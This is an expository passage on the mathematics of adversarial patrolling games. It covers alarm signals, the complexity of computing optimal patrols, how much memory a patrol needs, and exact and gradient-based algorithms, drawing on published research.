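### When the defender gets the information

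Alarms instead give the defender information about the attacker. On the line A–X–B with attack time 1, an observing attacker always succeeds against a patrol without alarms. With an alarm that identifies the target, a defender who waits at X reaches either end in time and catches every attack. If the alarm signals only that an attack has begun, he has to guess where and catches half of the attacks.

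Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti (2015), in *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals*, studied alarms that only narrow an attack down to a set of possible targets. For example, a camera might show poachers entering a reserve but not where they are heading. If there are no false alarms or missed detections, the defender's best strategy is to stay in one place until a signal arrives, then respond to it.

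This is because the patrol affects the outcome only through the defender's position when the signal comes. For each location, the defender can work out how well the best response from there protects the targets. If he moves between a good waiting place and a worse one, an attacker who can see him will strike while he is at the worse one, so he should always stay at the best location. An attacker who couldn't see him couldn't time the attack this way, and the defender might then do better to choose his waiting place at random.

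Basilico and colleagues found that waiting stays optimal even if the system misses a considerable share of attacks. In an example based on the site of Expo 2015 in Milan, waiting also stayed optimal with false alarm rates of up to 30 per cent.

The defender no longer has to plan a patrol, but planning the response is still hard. When a signal could mean any of several targets, he wants a route that reaches as many of them as possible before their attack times run out, or a random mixture of such routes. Basilico and colleagues show that this is hard by taking any network of *n* locations and adding a waiting place linked to all of them. Every original location is a target with attack time *n*, and there is only one signal. The defender can guarantee to catch every attack only if some route visits all *n* locations in *n* moves, and so visits each exactly once. Deciding whether a network has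 such a route is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete.

Deciding how well the defender can respond is therefore NP-hard, and finding his best strategy is FNP-hard, the equivalent for problems that ask for a solution instead of a yes or no. Approximating the best response is also APX-hard, so unless P equals NP, there is a limit to how close to the optimum any polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to get. This holds even if all attack times are equal and one route reaches every target in time. Basilico and colleagues' fast method guarantees only a fraction of the optimum that is inversely proportional to the number of possible targets, although it came close to the optimum in their tests.

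These results come from uncertainty about where the attack is. If each signal identifies a single target, the defender just takes the shortest path to it. But *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (De Nittis and Gatti, 2018) shows that an attacker who can strike more than once can exploit even a perfectly precise alarm, by setting off one alarm to draw the defender away and then striking the target the defender left. For a fixed number of attacks, the defender can compute his best play in time polynomial in the size of the map, but the problem is NP-hard if that number can grow. He also needs to know the number of attacks, because a plan made for one too many or too few can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of what the right plan would.

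## Why can no known fast algorithm guarantee the best patrol?

Counting visits gives an upper limit on protection, but the defender still has to find a patrol that comes close to it. No known algorithm does this quickly for every network. Hardness proofs show that such an algorithm would also solve problems for which computer scientists have sought fast algorithms for decades without success.

Finding a good patrol is the hard part. A computer can score a given finite-memory patrol in polynomial time in the size of the patrol and the attack times. For each move the defender might be making and each target, it calculates the probability that he reaches the target in time. When all targets are equally valuable, the lowest of these probabilities is the protection value. In pursuit games, by contrast, even a best response can be hard to compute.

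### Patrols and tours

Suppose every location in a network of *n* locations is a target with attack time *n*. As noted earlier, perfect protection is then possible exactly when the network has a tour that visits each location once. An algorithm that could decide whether perfect protection is possible could therefore decide whether any network has such a tour. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete, so deciding whether perfect protection is possible is NP-hard.

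Accepting a nearly optimal patrol does not help if the permitted error is small enough. Suppose the network has no tour, and compare two overlapping stretches of a route, moves 1 to *n* and moves 2 to *n* + 1. If the defender visited all *n* locations in both stretches, he would visit each location exactly once per stretch. The stretches share moves 2 to *n*, so move *n* + 1 would have to return him to the location he reached on move 1, completing a tour. Every route therefore misses at least one target in at least one of the two stretches. An attacker who picks one of the two starting moments and one of the *n* targets at random succeeds with probability at least 1/(2*n*), even if he never sees the defender.

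The value of such a game is therefore either exactly 1 or at most 1 − 1/(2*n*), which is 0.99 for 50 locations. If a fast algorithm always returned a patrol whose protection value was less than 1/(2*n*) below the best, scoring that patrol would reveal whether the network has a tour.

Brázdil and colleagues (2015) state this result for errors below 1/*n*, using an attack at the start of the patrol. The argument above allows for two starting moments because a single one can fail. For example, on the line A–X–B, a defender who starts at X can reach all three locations in three moves by going to A, back to X and on to B, although the line has no tour. *On-the-fly Adaptation of Patrolling Strategies in Changing Environments* (Brázdil, Klaška and colleagues, 2022) gives the threshold as 1/(2*n*).

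This form of hardness weakens as the map grows. With 500 locations, it rules out only a fast algorithm guaranteed to come within a tenth of a percentage point of the best patrol, and leaves open whether one could always come within five percentage points.

### Deadlines that never end

A tour is a list of only *n* locations. When attack times differ, the defender may have to visit some targets much more often than others, and a route that visits every target often enough may take far longer to repeat. Ho and Ouaknine (2014) studied this situation with drones in *The Cyclic-Routing UAV Problem is PSPACE-Complete*. Each target has a revisit deadline, the longest time allowed between visits, and the question is whether a given number of drones can meet all the deadlines forever.

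Drucker, Ho and colleagues, in *Cyclic-Routing of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, connect these deadlines to attacks. The time between scans of a target plus the guards' response time must not exceed the time an intrusion takes. If an intrusion takes 20 minutes and guards need 5 minutes to arrive, a drone has to return at least every 15 minutes.

With one drone, this is the question of whether perfect protection exists. If a patrol is certain to catch every attack, every route it produces must return to each target within the attack time. The defender can therefore follow any one of those routes without randomizing, and it makes no difference whether the attacker can see him.

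The problem is in PSPACE because a computer can search for such a route without storing all of it. What the defender can do next depends only on where he is and how long ago he visited each target. There are finitely many such situations, so a route that meets the deadlines forever must eventually return to an earlier one, and the defender can repeat the part in between. With 20 targets of attack time 50, there can be more than 10³³ situations, but describing one takes only the defender's location and 20 small numbers. A search can extend a route one move at a time and store only the current situation, the one it is trying to return to and a count of the moves.

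### How a route can solve a logic puzzle

Ho and Ouaknine proved that the problem is also PSPACE-hard, even for a single drone. Their proof turns Periodic SAT, a PSPACE-complete logic puzzle, into a map with deadlines.

A satisfiability (SAT) puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions to hold. Periodic SAT repeats the puzzle in endless rounds, each with its own copy of the variables, and the clauses can link one round's values to the next. For example, take one variable *x* and two clauses: "*x* is true in this round or the next" and "*x* is false in this round or the next". The only solutions alternate between true and false. With more variables, the clauses can make the values count upwards in binary, so a solution may not repeat for exponentially many rounds.

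The defender walks laps of the map. Each lap starts at the top, passes through a column of blocks to the bottom, and returns to the top by a separate link. The column has one block for each variable in the current round, followed by one for each variable in the next round. The defender crosses each block either from left to right or from right to left. One direction stands for true and the other for false, so a lap assigns a value to every variable in both rounds.

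Each clause is represented by a target just off the column. The defender can reach it by a short detour only while crossing the block of a variable that appears in the clause, in the direction that satisfies the clause. Inside a block he follows a snaking path, and his direction determines which pairs of neighbouring locations he passes in succession. The detour fits between one such pair. If no variable satisfies the clause, he cannot visit its target without missing a deadline.

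The tight deadlines keep the defender on this course. A lap takes as long as the strictest deadline allows, and he spends half of it in the column and half returning to the top. In each lap he has time to visit every clause target exactly once, and if he skips one for a lap, he misses its deadline.

The route must also be consistent from one lap to the next, because the lower half of one lap and the upper half of the following lap assign values to the same round. For each variable, Ho and Ouaknine place a left and a right checkpoint, which the defender passes in both the upper and the lower block. If he crosses the lower block from left to right and then, in the next lap, crosses the upper block in the same direction, he returns to both checkpoints after about the same time and meets both deadlines. If he instead crosses the upper block from right to left, he reaches the left checkpoint only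 after crossing the whole block, and he is late. With ten clauses, the deadline leaves 40 time units for detours, while the crossing takes at least 250.

A route that meets every deadline forever therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution for all rounds. The number of locations grows in proportion to the number of variables times the number of clauses, and the travel times and deadlines also stay small, so a computer can build the map quickly. Replacing each longer link with a chain of stops represents the same map as a network whose links all have length one.

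The extra difficulty comes from having to repeat the visits forever. Ho and Ouaknine note that the problem would be NP-complete if the drone only had to visit each target once before its deadline.

### Cycles of billions of laps

The PSPACE result corrected a claim by Basilico and colleagues (2012) that finding a fixed patrol with perfect protection is NP-complete. The reduction from tours does show that the problem is NP-hard. To place it in NP, they argued that if a perfect patrol exists, one exists whose cycle has at most as many moves as the largest attack time divided by the shortest travel time. A computer could check such a short cycle quickly.

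Ho and Ouaknine found a map with only four locations, numbered 0 to 3, where the bound fails. The claimed limit there is 10 moves, but the shortest cycle that meets the deadlines has 11:

3, 2, 0, 1, 0, 2, 3, 0, 2, 1, 0.

They confirmed this with a model checker, a program that examines every possible behaviour of a system. A search that stopped at 10 moves would wrongly report that no perfect patrol exists.

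Raising the limit slightly is not enough, because another family of maps shows that it can fall short by far more than one move. In these maps, the defender repeatedly walks down a chain of stages and returns to the top. Each stage splits into parallel branches that rejoin below, and the number of branches is a different prime at each stage, starting with 2, 3 and 5. The deadlines force him to take the branches of every stage in rotation. He repeats the route only when all the rotations line up again, which takes 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 laps with three stages. With ten stages, the map has 129 branches, and the shortest cycle is about 6.5 billion laps.

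A problem can require long cycles and still be in NP, because a long route can have a short description. In this family, the rule "take the next branch at every stage" describes the whole route. PSPACE-completeness is a stronger obstacle, because unless NP equals PSPACE, some maps have a perfect patrol but no short proof of any kind that it exists.

When travel times are all equal and only the deadlines matter, as in the pinwheel problem described earlier, some difficulty remains, but how much is less clear. The pinwheel problem is NP-hard when the input gives only the number of targets with each attack time, which can be a very short description of a very large problem. *Finite Pinwheel Scheduling* (2025) reports that when the input lists every target, it is not known whether the problem is NP-hard or whether it is in NP. Some researchers conjecture that it is PSPACE-complete. Drucker and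 colleagues report that a version in which scans take different lengths of time is NP-hard, but they found no result that gives its exact complexity class.

### A near-optimal patrol in exponential time

The proofs so far concern perfect protection or very small errors. On most maps, the best patrol is random and has a protection value below 1. Brázdil and colleagues (2015) proved that an optimal patrol always exists. They also proved that, for any margin *ε*, an algorithm can compute in exponential time a finite-memory patrol whose protection value is within *ε* of the best.

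The algorithm works with short-term plans. If the longest attack takes *d* steps, the outcome of an attack that starts now depends only on the next *d* moves. A plan therefore records the defender's location, the probability of each next move, and the probability that he will visit each target within 1, 2, ..., *d* moves. A plan's value is the probability that he reaches the least protected target before an attack there would succeed.

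After each move, the defender needs a new plan that keeps the promises of the old one. For a target *u* and a horizon of *k* moves, this means:

P(visit *u* within *k* moves) = P(next move goes to *u*) + the sum, over every other location *v*, of P(next move goes to *v*) × P(visit *u* within *k* − 1 moves from *v*).

The coin flip on the line A–X–B satisfies this rule. From X, the defender goes to A with probability 1/2. Otherwise he goes to B, returns to X, and then goes to A with probability 1/2. His probability of visiting A within three moves is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

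Probabilities can take any value, so there are infinitely many possible plans. But small changes to the probabilities of an optimal patrol change its protection only slightly. The algorithm can therefore consider only multiples of roughly *ε*/(*dn*), which leaves a finite number of plans. It adds plans to a pool, starting with those worth most, until the pool contains a set in which each plan can be followed by other plans from the same set. The defender then follows these plans forever, using the current plan as his memory.

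The number of steps is at most (*dn*/*ε*) raised to a power proportional to *d*²*n*². For the ten doors with attack time 5 and a margin of 0.1, this is 500 to the power of 2,500 if the unstated constant is 1, a number with more than 6,700 digits. The guard can solve that case by hand by pairing the doors. The theorem proves that a near-optimal patrol is computable but gives no practical method for finding one.

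There is a wide gap between this algorithm and the hardness results. The reduction from tours rules out fast algorithms with errors below about 1/*n*. Ho and Ouaknine's proof shows a stronger kind of hardness, but only for much smaller errors. If no perfect patrol exists, the defender must miss a deadline before any situation repeats, but that may take exponentially many moves, so an attacker who has to guess the moment might succeed only with exponentially small probability. As Brázdil and colleagues point out, the proof therefore excludes only algorithms whose error is exponentially small in the size of the map.

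### What the proofs leave open

All these results are about worst cases. An algorithm that fails on a few contrived maps may still work on every map people want to patrol. Ho and Ouaknine's maps need deadlines tuned to within a small fraction of a lap, and there is no reason to expect that in real buildings. Basilico and colleagues' constraint solver found fixed patrols for most of their large test maps within seconds. Ho and Ouaknine also mention a 2013 claim that the problem is merely NP-complete when targets are points on a flat plane and travel times are rounded distances. They left open how that case relates to their own.

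*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity, makes the same point about NP-complete problems in general. Even if P differs from NP, existing solvers could handle the cases that matter perfectly well. P could also equal NP through an algorithm that is too slow to use.

The hardness results also depend on unproved assumptions. The result on tours assumes that P differs from NP. Fortnow believes this but does not expect people or machines to prove it in his lifetime. The result on repeated deadlines needs only the weaker assumption that P differs from PSPACE. If P turned out to equal NP, computers could find tours in polynomial time, but deciding whether perfect protection exists might still be hard.

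Neither assumption implies how long the best algorithm must take. Researchers used to estimate this from the exponential time hypothesis, which implied that many standard network problems take time exponential in the number of locations. The hypothesis has since been refuted, so estimates for patrols that rely on it no longer have support. NP-hardness alone does not rule out an algorithm that takes about 2^√*n* steps, which is only 1,024 when *n* is 100.

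A lower bound that loses its support may still be true, and losing that support doesn't give us a faster algorithm. Computational Complexity explains that the new method for 3-SAT doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears, and the best algorithms for the tour problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. Speeding up every problem in NP this way would require a far faster method for 3-SAT than the current one.

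### Why static guards are easier to place

A patrolling game can be hard even with one defender and one attacker whose aims the defender knows exactly. The corresponding problem with stationary guards is easy, although there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to post 20 guards at 100 targets. The attacker cares only about the probability that each target has a guard, and a suitable random placement can achieve any 100 probabilities that add up to 20. An algorithm can therefore search over 100 numbers instead of all the placements.

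A moving defender has no such shortcut. His chance of reaching one target in time depends on which others he visits on the way, and an attacker who is watching can wait until the chances favour an attack. Travel matters less on a fully connected network, and the earlier calculation for six targets worth 6, 3 and 2 worked in much the same way as the static one.

Static games become hard to solve when the defender is unsure what the attacker wants. In *Open problem*, Conitzer (2026) describes a version in which the attacker may be one of several types, each valuing the targets differently, and the defender knows only how likely each type is. Conitzer and his colleagues have shown that computing the defender's best strategy to commit to is NP-hard in this version.

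In the same game without commitment, both sides choose at the same time, and the problem is to compute a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which neither the defender nor any type of attacker can gain by changing only its own strategy. Conitzer and his colleagues have an algorithm for this that appears to be fast, but they can't prove that it always runs in polynomial time. With a single type of attacker, a similar but simpler algorithm provably runs in polynomial time, even if that attacker can strike several targets.

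This reverses the usual pattern. In two-player games whose payoffs fit in an ordinary table, computing the best commitment takes polynomial time, but computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. A fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium would therefore also solve a whole class of problems that have no known fast algorithm.

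## How much must a patrol remember, and where do exact programmes stop?

A computer can search only for patrols described by a finite number of unknowns, so the programmer must first decide what the defender may remember. If the defender knows only his current location, the unknowns are one probability for each link of the map. Remembering anything else adds unknowns, but on some maps it greatly improves protection.

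### When the current location is not enough

Vorobeychik, An and Tambe (2012) use the line A–X–B with attack time 4 in *Adversarial Patrolling Games* to show that positional patrols can fall short. As shown earlier, a defender on this line who ignores which end he came from loses half his protection.

A longer corridor makes this worse. Suppose there are two stops, X and Y, between A and B, and an attack takes 6 time units. Walking back and forth still catches every attack. A positional defender must choose his direction at random at both stops, and the attacker can strike A as the defender leaves Y for B. Let *x* be the probability that a defender at Y walks straight on to X and then A. He has time for at most one wrong turn, so he reaches A in time with probability *x*(2 − *x*). For the corresponding attack on B, the probability is *y*(2 − *y*), where *y* is the probability that a defender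 at X walks straight to B. The product of *x* and *y* is at most 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. A positional patrol therefore has a protection value of at most 7/16, or about 0.44.

The gap widens as the corridor grows. The time a defender needs to cross it by tossing a coin at every stop grows with the square of its length, while a steady walker's round trip grows only in proportion to the length. Favouring one direction speeds up the defender's trips that way but slows the trips back. Klaška and colleagues note that the difference in protection between positional and finite-memory patrols can reach 100 per cent.

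Positional patrols are enough when every attack takes a single step, the game is zero-sum, and both players discount the future at the same rate, as in *Infinite Horizon Adversarial Patrolling on Networks* by Vorobeychik, An and Tambe. A classical theorem then guarantees that some positional patrol is optimal, because only the defender's location matters for the rest of the game. If attacks take longer, the rest of the game also depends on whether an attack is already under way, which the defender cannot see.

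One-step attacks can also require memory if the players discount the future at different rates. Vorobeychik and colleagues give an example with two targets worth 1 each and a worthless dead end that the defender can never leave. From either target, the defender can stay, cross to the other target or enter the dead end. Each step of delay multiplies the attacker's gain by 0.9 and the defender's loss by 0.1, so the defender wants the attacker to wait. He can encourage this by committing to enter the dead end later. If he picks a target at random for two steps and then enters the dead end, the attacker gains 0.9² = 0.81 by waiting and only an expected 0.5 by attacking at once. When the attacker waits, the defender loses 0.1² = 0.01.

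A positional defender cannot choose when to enter the dead end. At each target he has a fixed probability of entering it, so he sometimes does so too early. Vorobeychik and colleagues conclude that any positional patrol loses at least 0.08, but this figure is wrong. If the defender stays, crosses and enters the dead end with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the attacker prefers to wait (0.64 against 0.60), and the defender loses only about 0.02.

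Their conclusion that memory helps still holds, and the advantage is larger than their figures suggest. A defender who counts steps can put off the dead end for six steps, because 0.9⁶ is more than 0.5, and then loses only 0.000001. No positional patrol can get its loss below about 0.0003, because the attacker will wait only if the defender enters the dead end with probability at least 1/9 from one of the targets, and the defender cannot put off reaching that target for long.

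### Why a list of recent locations can fail

Basilico and colleagues proved that a defender sometimes does better by remembering his last few locations. They also claimed that every map has a limit beyond which remembering more locations brings no gain.

Brázdil and colleagues disproved this claim with the five doors described earlier. The guard does best to toss a coin at every step to choose between two loops, A–B and C–D–E, which both advance at every step whichever one he follows. Suppose he remembers only the last ten cameras, and the coin comes up heads ten times in a row. He then remembers only A, B, A, B and so on, which tells him whether the step is odd or even, but not whether C, D or E is due next. An attacker who has counted the steps from the start knows which is due. Ten heads in a row are rare, but the attacker can wait for them, and a longer memory only makes the attacker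 wait longer.

No patrol that works without a clock is as good. Brázdil and colleagues prove that every optimal patrol for the five doors follows the two-loop pattern once the guard has visited every door. So however many recent locations the guard remembers, they are not enough, but a counter from one to six is. If he also knows where he is, he only has to distinguish three possible steps of the six-step cycle at A or B, and two at C, D or E.

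Brázdil and colleagues also proved that every map has a best patrol. The proof has to rule out the possibility that every patrol can be slightly improved. They take a sequence of patrols whose protection values approach the value of the game. After any given history of moves, each patrol assigns probabilities to the next move. Because these probabilities lie between 0 and 1, they converge along some infinite subsequence of the patrols. Repeating this for one history after another produces a limit patrol.

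Suppose an attacker could push the limit patrol's payoff clearly below the value of the game. He could do so with a plan that ends after finitely many steps. Over those steps, patrols far along the sequence behave almost exactly like the limit, so the same plan would also push their payoffs clearly below the value. This contradicts the fact that their guaranteed payoffs come as close to the value as we like. The limit patrol is therefore optimal, but the proof does not show what it looks like or how much memory it needs.

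### Folding an endless patrol into a finite one

A finite-memory patrol is a positional patrol on a larger map. Kůr and colleagues describe its locations as pairs of a place and a memory value. On the line, X splits into "X, coming from A" and "X, coming from B", and going back and forth becomes positional on the four resulting locations. The larger map has more unknowns, because with *m* memory values at every place, each link of the original map becomes *m*² possible links.

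The attacker sees the defender's moves but may not see his memory. Klaška and colleagues score a patrol as if the attacker could see both, so the score never overstates the patrol's protection. The score is exact if the moves determine each new memory value and the defender can get from any combination of location and memory value he uses to any other, because an attacker who watches for long enough can then work out the memory.

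Klaška and colleagues also prove that finite-memory patrols come as close to the optimum as one likes. Brázdil and colleagues had shown this for links of length one. The newer proof also covers links of any length and defenders who sometimes overlook an attack. It works by folding an optimal patrol, which may depend on its entire history, into a finite one:

1. For each history, draw the tree of everything the defender might do during the longest attack time *d*, with the probability of each move. The outcome of an attack that starts now depends only on this tree.
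2. Call two histories similar if they end at the same place and the probabilities in their trees differ by at most a small number δ. Up to such differences, there are only finitely many trees.
3. Any sufficiently long history therefore contains two similar points more than *d* moves apart. When the defender reaches the later one, he resets his memory to the earlier one and carries on from there.

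The defender then remembers only histories up to a certain length, and there are finitely many of those. Each reset barely changes the probabilities of his next moves. It also never takes him to a history where the patrol is weak, because an optimal patrol protects every target with at least the value of the game after every history. As δ shrinks, the folded patrol's protection approaches the optimum. On the line, the defender has the same plan every time he leaves A, so folding after two laps gives the back-and-forth patrol.

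This construction allows far too many memory values to be useful. Both groups leave open whether some finite-memory patrol is always exactly optimal, and Klaška and colleagues also call finding the best memory size an open problem. In practice, people try small memories and see how much each increase helps.

### Why the average of two good patrols can be bad

Once the memory is fixed, the remaining task is to choose the probabilities. Let π(*i*, *j*) be the probability that the defender moves from *i* to *j*, and let *r*ₖ(*i*) be his chance of reaching target *t* within *k* moves from *i*. Then *r*₀(*i*) = 0 and

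*r*ₖ(*i*) = π(*i*, *t*) + the sum, over every other location *j*, of π(*i*, *j*) × *r*ₖ₋₁(*j*).

The exponential-time algorithm described earlier uses the same rule but lets the defender change his probabilities at every step. Here the same unknown probabilities apply each time he returns to a location. The chance of catching an attack of length *d* expands to a sum over routes, where each term is a product of up to *d* unknowns.

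A small example shows why such products cause trouble. On a ring of four rooms with attack time 4, a defender who always walks clockwise catches every attack, and so does one who always walks anticlockwise. If he instead goes clockwise with probability *q* at every step, the attacker waits until he is about to enter the room opposite the target. From that room, the defender must make two moves in the same direction to arrive in time, which happens with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². This probability is 1 when *q* is 0 or 1, but only 1/2 when *q* = 1/2.

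Standard optimisation methods rely on the average of two solutions being at least as good as the worse of them. Problems with this property are called convex, and for these problems a method that keeps making small improvements ends at the best solution. Patrolling is not convex. On the ring, both peaks are equally high, but on other maps such a method can stop at a lower peak.

Giving every *r*ₖ(*i*) its own variable shortens the products, because each equation then multiplies only two unknowns at a time. However, the programme gets longer and the local optima remain. Basilico and colleagues use a variable for every combination of target, starting location, current location and step. With 75 locations, 15 targets and an attack time of 50, that can mean up to 4.2 million variables. If the defender remembers two locations instead of one, the maximum rises to about 24 billion. The recursion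 above, which is of the kind Vorobeychik and colleagues use, does not track the current location separately, so it needs only 56,250 variables in the positional case.

The recursion must also exclude routes that have already visited the target. The version printed in *Adversarial Patrolling Games* includes them, so it counts a second visit as added protection. For three cameras, attack time 2 and a random pick at every step, it gives a 2/3 probability of catching the attack instead of the correct 5/9. The later paper on discounted games corrects this.

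### Shrinking the map before solving it

If the game is zero-sum, Basilico and colleagues maximise the defender's worst-case score with one such programme. If the players value the targets differently, the researchers solve one programme for each attack that might be the attacker's best response, and keep the best result. On ordinary building maps, these programmes ran out of memory on a machine with 4 gigabytes, so the researchers first reduce the game in three ways.

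They first remove moves that never help the defender. He doesn't need locations that lie on no shortest path between two targets, and he gains nothing by waiting anywhere that is not a target. The uniformed policeman gained by pausing between targets only because his attacker could not see him there.

They then remove attacks that never help the attacker. Suppose a defender at one location can reach the target in time only by passing through a second location. The attacker does better to strike while the defender is at the first location, so the programme can ignore attacks that begin when the defender is at the second.

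Finally, they merge stretches of corridor into single long moves, during which the defender cannot turn back. This could help an attacker who sees the defender inside a stretch, because he then knows where the defender will come out. The lossless version therefore merges locations only where knowing this doesn't help him. A lossy version merges more, and requires only that the defender can still reach every target in time.

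How much this saves depends on the shape of the map. The table gives average reductions and the largest zero-sum games solved.

| Map | Attacks removed | Locations merged without loss | Largest map, lossless | Largest map, lossy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open line | 95% | 70% | 200 locations | not needed |
| Closed ring | 41% | none | 44 locations | 84 locations |
| Building plans | 58% | 20% | 75 locations | 166 locations |

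A line shrinks so much because the attacker almost always does best to wait until the defender is at one end. A ring has no ends, so nearly every location matters to some attack. For the building plans, the paper's introduction gives 15 targets on the 75-location maps and 30 on the 166-location maps, but its experiments section puts targets at 10 per cent of locations, which would be about 8 and 17.

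All these patrols are positional. To measure how much this restriction lowers the score, the authors used maps on which a fixed route catches every attack but no positional patrol does. The positional patrols kept at least 99 per cent of the optimal score, and at least 85 per cent after lossy merging. This score makes weak patrols look better than they are. With 15 equally valuable targets, a defender who stops no attacks scores 93 per cent, and a score of 99 per cent means a protection value of 0.85.

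The same caution applies to their theorem that the best positional patrol always achieves at least half the optimal score. A defender who never leaves his most valuable target already achieves that, since the second most valuable target is worth at most half the total.

### Searching for fixed routes

Basilico and colleagues use a separate solver to look for a fixed route that catches every attack. It builds the route one target at a time. When some other target can no longer be reached before its deadline, even by the shortest path, it backs up and tries a different target. On large maps, the search almost never finished when it tried targets in a fixed order, but it usually finished when it tried the least visited target first. With the least-visited rule, the solver handled more than 90 per cent of maps with up to 500 targets, typically within 10 seconds.

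Most of those maps were probably easy. With *n* targets, each deadline was drawn at random from a range up to 2*n*² times the longest distance between two targets. A round trip of all the targets takes at most *n* times that distance, and a deadline has only about a 1/(2*n*) chance of falling below this limit. On about 60 per cent of the maps, no deadline was that short, so visiting the targets in any order would have worked.

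The routes that the solver finds are correct, but a perfect route may exist even when it finds none. Its best configuration does not consider routes longer than the largest attack time, and Ho and Ouaknine's four-location map showed that every perfect route can be longer than that.

Even so, looking for a fixed route first is worthwhile. On maps that had one, the general programme took about a thousand times as long as the special solver, and its positional patrols still let some attacks through.

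### Three programmes for an impatient attacker

Vorobeychik and colleagues let the defender remember his last *K* locations, where *K* = 1 means a positional patrol. They offer three programmes that differ in generality and speed.

The most general programme allows the players to have different values and discount rates, so it has to compute exactly what the attacker will do after each history. It uses yes-or-no variables for whether he attacks and which target he chooses, as well as the products of probabilities. Solving it for a ring of nine targets took nearly 300 seconds.

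The second programme allows only a few values for each probability, such as multiples of 0.1. Every product then contains a yes-or-no variable, so ordinary linear inequalities can express the product. A solver can find the best solution to this simplified problem without getting stuck at a local optimum. Steps of 0.1 were fine enough in all the tests. The programme solved the same nine-target problems in less than 2 seconds, but it reached its limits at about 50 targets.

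The third programme is for zero-sum games with a shared discount factor and needs no yes-or-no variables. It gives each history a number *V*, the most the attacker can still expect to gain after seeing it. *V* must be at least what he gets by striking any target now, and at least the discounted average of *V* after the defender's next move. The programme minimises the sum of these numbers, which pushes each one down to the value of the attacker's better option, striking now or waiting. It solved games with 1,000 targets in under 200 seconds.

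Those large games were much simpler than the ones in the previous sections. Attacks took one step, so positional patrols were enough, and the defender started from a base with a direct link to every target. The target values were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the defender could visit only one target per step. Whatever his patrol, an attacker who struck immediately would expect to gain about 0.95, so even a perfect solver could not have improved much on a careless patrol.

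Games with longer attacks are much harder to solve. Vorobeychik and colleagues measured how much memory helps the patrol, and how much computation it adds, in games with 10 targets and an attack time of 3.

| Locations remembered | Attacker's expected gain | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.3 seconds |
| 2 | 0.48 | 7 seconds |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1,325 seconds |

Remembering a second location cut the attacker's gain by 0.04. Remembering a third cut it by another 0.01, which is within the margin of error, and took 185 times as long. The authors treat the three-location result as the optimum, but the paper doesn't show that three locations are enough for attacks of length 3. The defender could also return to a well-connected base, so he needed memory less than he would on a corridor, where a single bit can double his protection.

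The third programme guarantees only a local optimum. On rings of four to nine targets, it still did about as well as the second programme. Poor local optima were a problem in a related task, in which the defender also pays to build the links before he patrols them. With 20 targets and a cost of 0.02 per link, the programme with stepped probabilities spent 0.45 on links on average, enough for about 22. Two solvers for the version with continuous probabilities spent 3.14 and 7.35, enough for about 157 and 367 links, but lowered the attacker's gain only from 0.82 to 0.77 and 0.78.

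### A dispute about constraints

*Adversarial Patrolling Games* also criticises the programme that Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni published in 2009, on which their 2012 article builds. Vorobeychik and his co-authors object that it considers only some of the attacker's strategies and may contain unnecessary constraints, which make its patrols worse than they need to be. They tested this in the setting the older programme assumes, with a perfectly patient attacker and one-step attacks on random networks of up to 20 targets. The attacker gained less against their patrols than against the older programme's, although the difference narrowed as the number of targets grew.

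The detailed explanation is in an online supplement, but the 2012 formulation contains at least one constraint of this kind. It requires the patrol to protect against attacks that start when the defender is at any location, including locations the patrol never visits. Suppose rooms A and B are adjacent, each worth 1 with attack time 2, and a storeroom worth 0.1 is five moves away. Going back and forth between A and B limits the attacker to 0.1. But the programme also includes an attack on A that starts while the defender is in the storeroom. No defender could get back in time, so the programme assigns the attacker a gain of 1 against every patrol and rates the good patrol no better than any other.

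The 2012 article itself comes closest to a reply. Basilico and colleagues point out that their programme sometimes predicts an attacker who waits for the defender to visit a place the defender never goes. When this happens, they solve the game again with some targets left unguarded and keep the best result. In the storeroom example, this works only if the solver happens to return a patrol that skips the storeroom, because a patrol that goes there makes the prediction look consistent and doesn't trigger the correction. The problem did not come up in their tests on building plans, where every attack took long enough for the defender to reach the target from anywhere on the map.

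### Several defenders

Adding defenders makes the programmes grow even faster than adding memory, because the patrol must specify a joint move for every combination of positions. With ten targets, one defender has 10 possible positions, two defenders have 45 combinations and three have 120. If the patrol also depends on the last three positions, there are up to 1,000 histories for one defender, about 91,000 for two and 1.7 million for three.

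Vorobeychik and colleagues can quickly check whether a joint move is possible by matching each defender to a different next location, but they have no way to avoid listing all the combinations. They suggest looking for conditions under which each defender's patrol could be computed separately, as is possible with stationary guards.

Klaška and colleagues argue that handling 20 to 30 targets is enough for most single-defender applications, because one defender can protect a larger number only weakly. Larger sites therefore need teams of defenders, which these programmes handle worst.

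## How do gradient methods compute patrols for realistic maps?

Exact programmes search for the best patrol of a given form, and on maps with long attacks they often run out of time or memory. Gradient methods start from a random patrol and improve it in small steps until no small change helps. They don't guarantee that the result is the best patrol, but they can handle long attacks, links of different lengths and several memory values per location on the same map.

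### Climbing from a random patrol

In the ring of four rooms from the previous section, the only unknown is *q*, the probability of going clockwise, and the protection is *q*² + (1 − *q*)². At *q* = 0.6 the protection is 0.52 and its slope is 4*q* − 2 = 0.4, so a gradient method increases *q*. At 0.7 the protection is 0.58 and the slope is steeper. Further steps lead to *q* = 1, which gives full protection. Starting at *q* = 0.4 leads to *q* = 0, which also gives full protection. Only a start at exactly 0.5 makes no progress, because the slope there is zero.

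Real maps have far more unknowns. With 18 locations, all directly linked, and four memory values at each, the defender has 4,896 possible moves between states, where a state is a location together with a memory value. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each of these probabilities. Klaška and colleagues built their algorithm, Regstar, around it:

1. Give every location the same number of memory values, and choose the probabilities of all moves between states at random.
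2. For each move and each target, calculate the probability of catching an attack on that target that starts with that move. The most damaging attack determines the patrol's score.
3. Calculate the gradient of the score.
4. Change all the probabilities a little in the direction of the gradient. Then cut off any that fall below 0 or rise above 1, and rescale them so that those leaving each state add up to 1.
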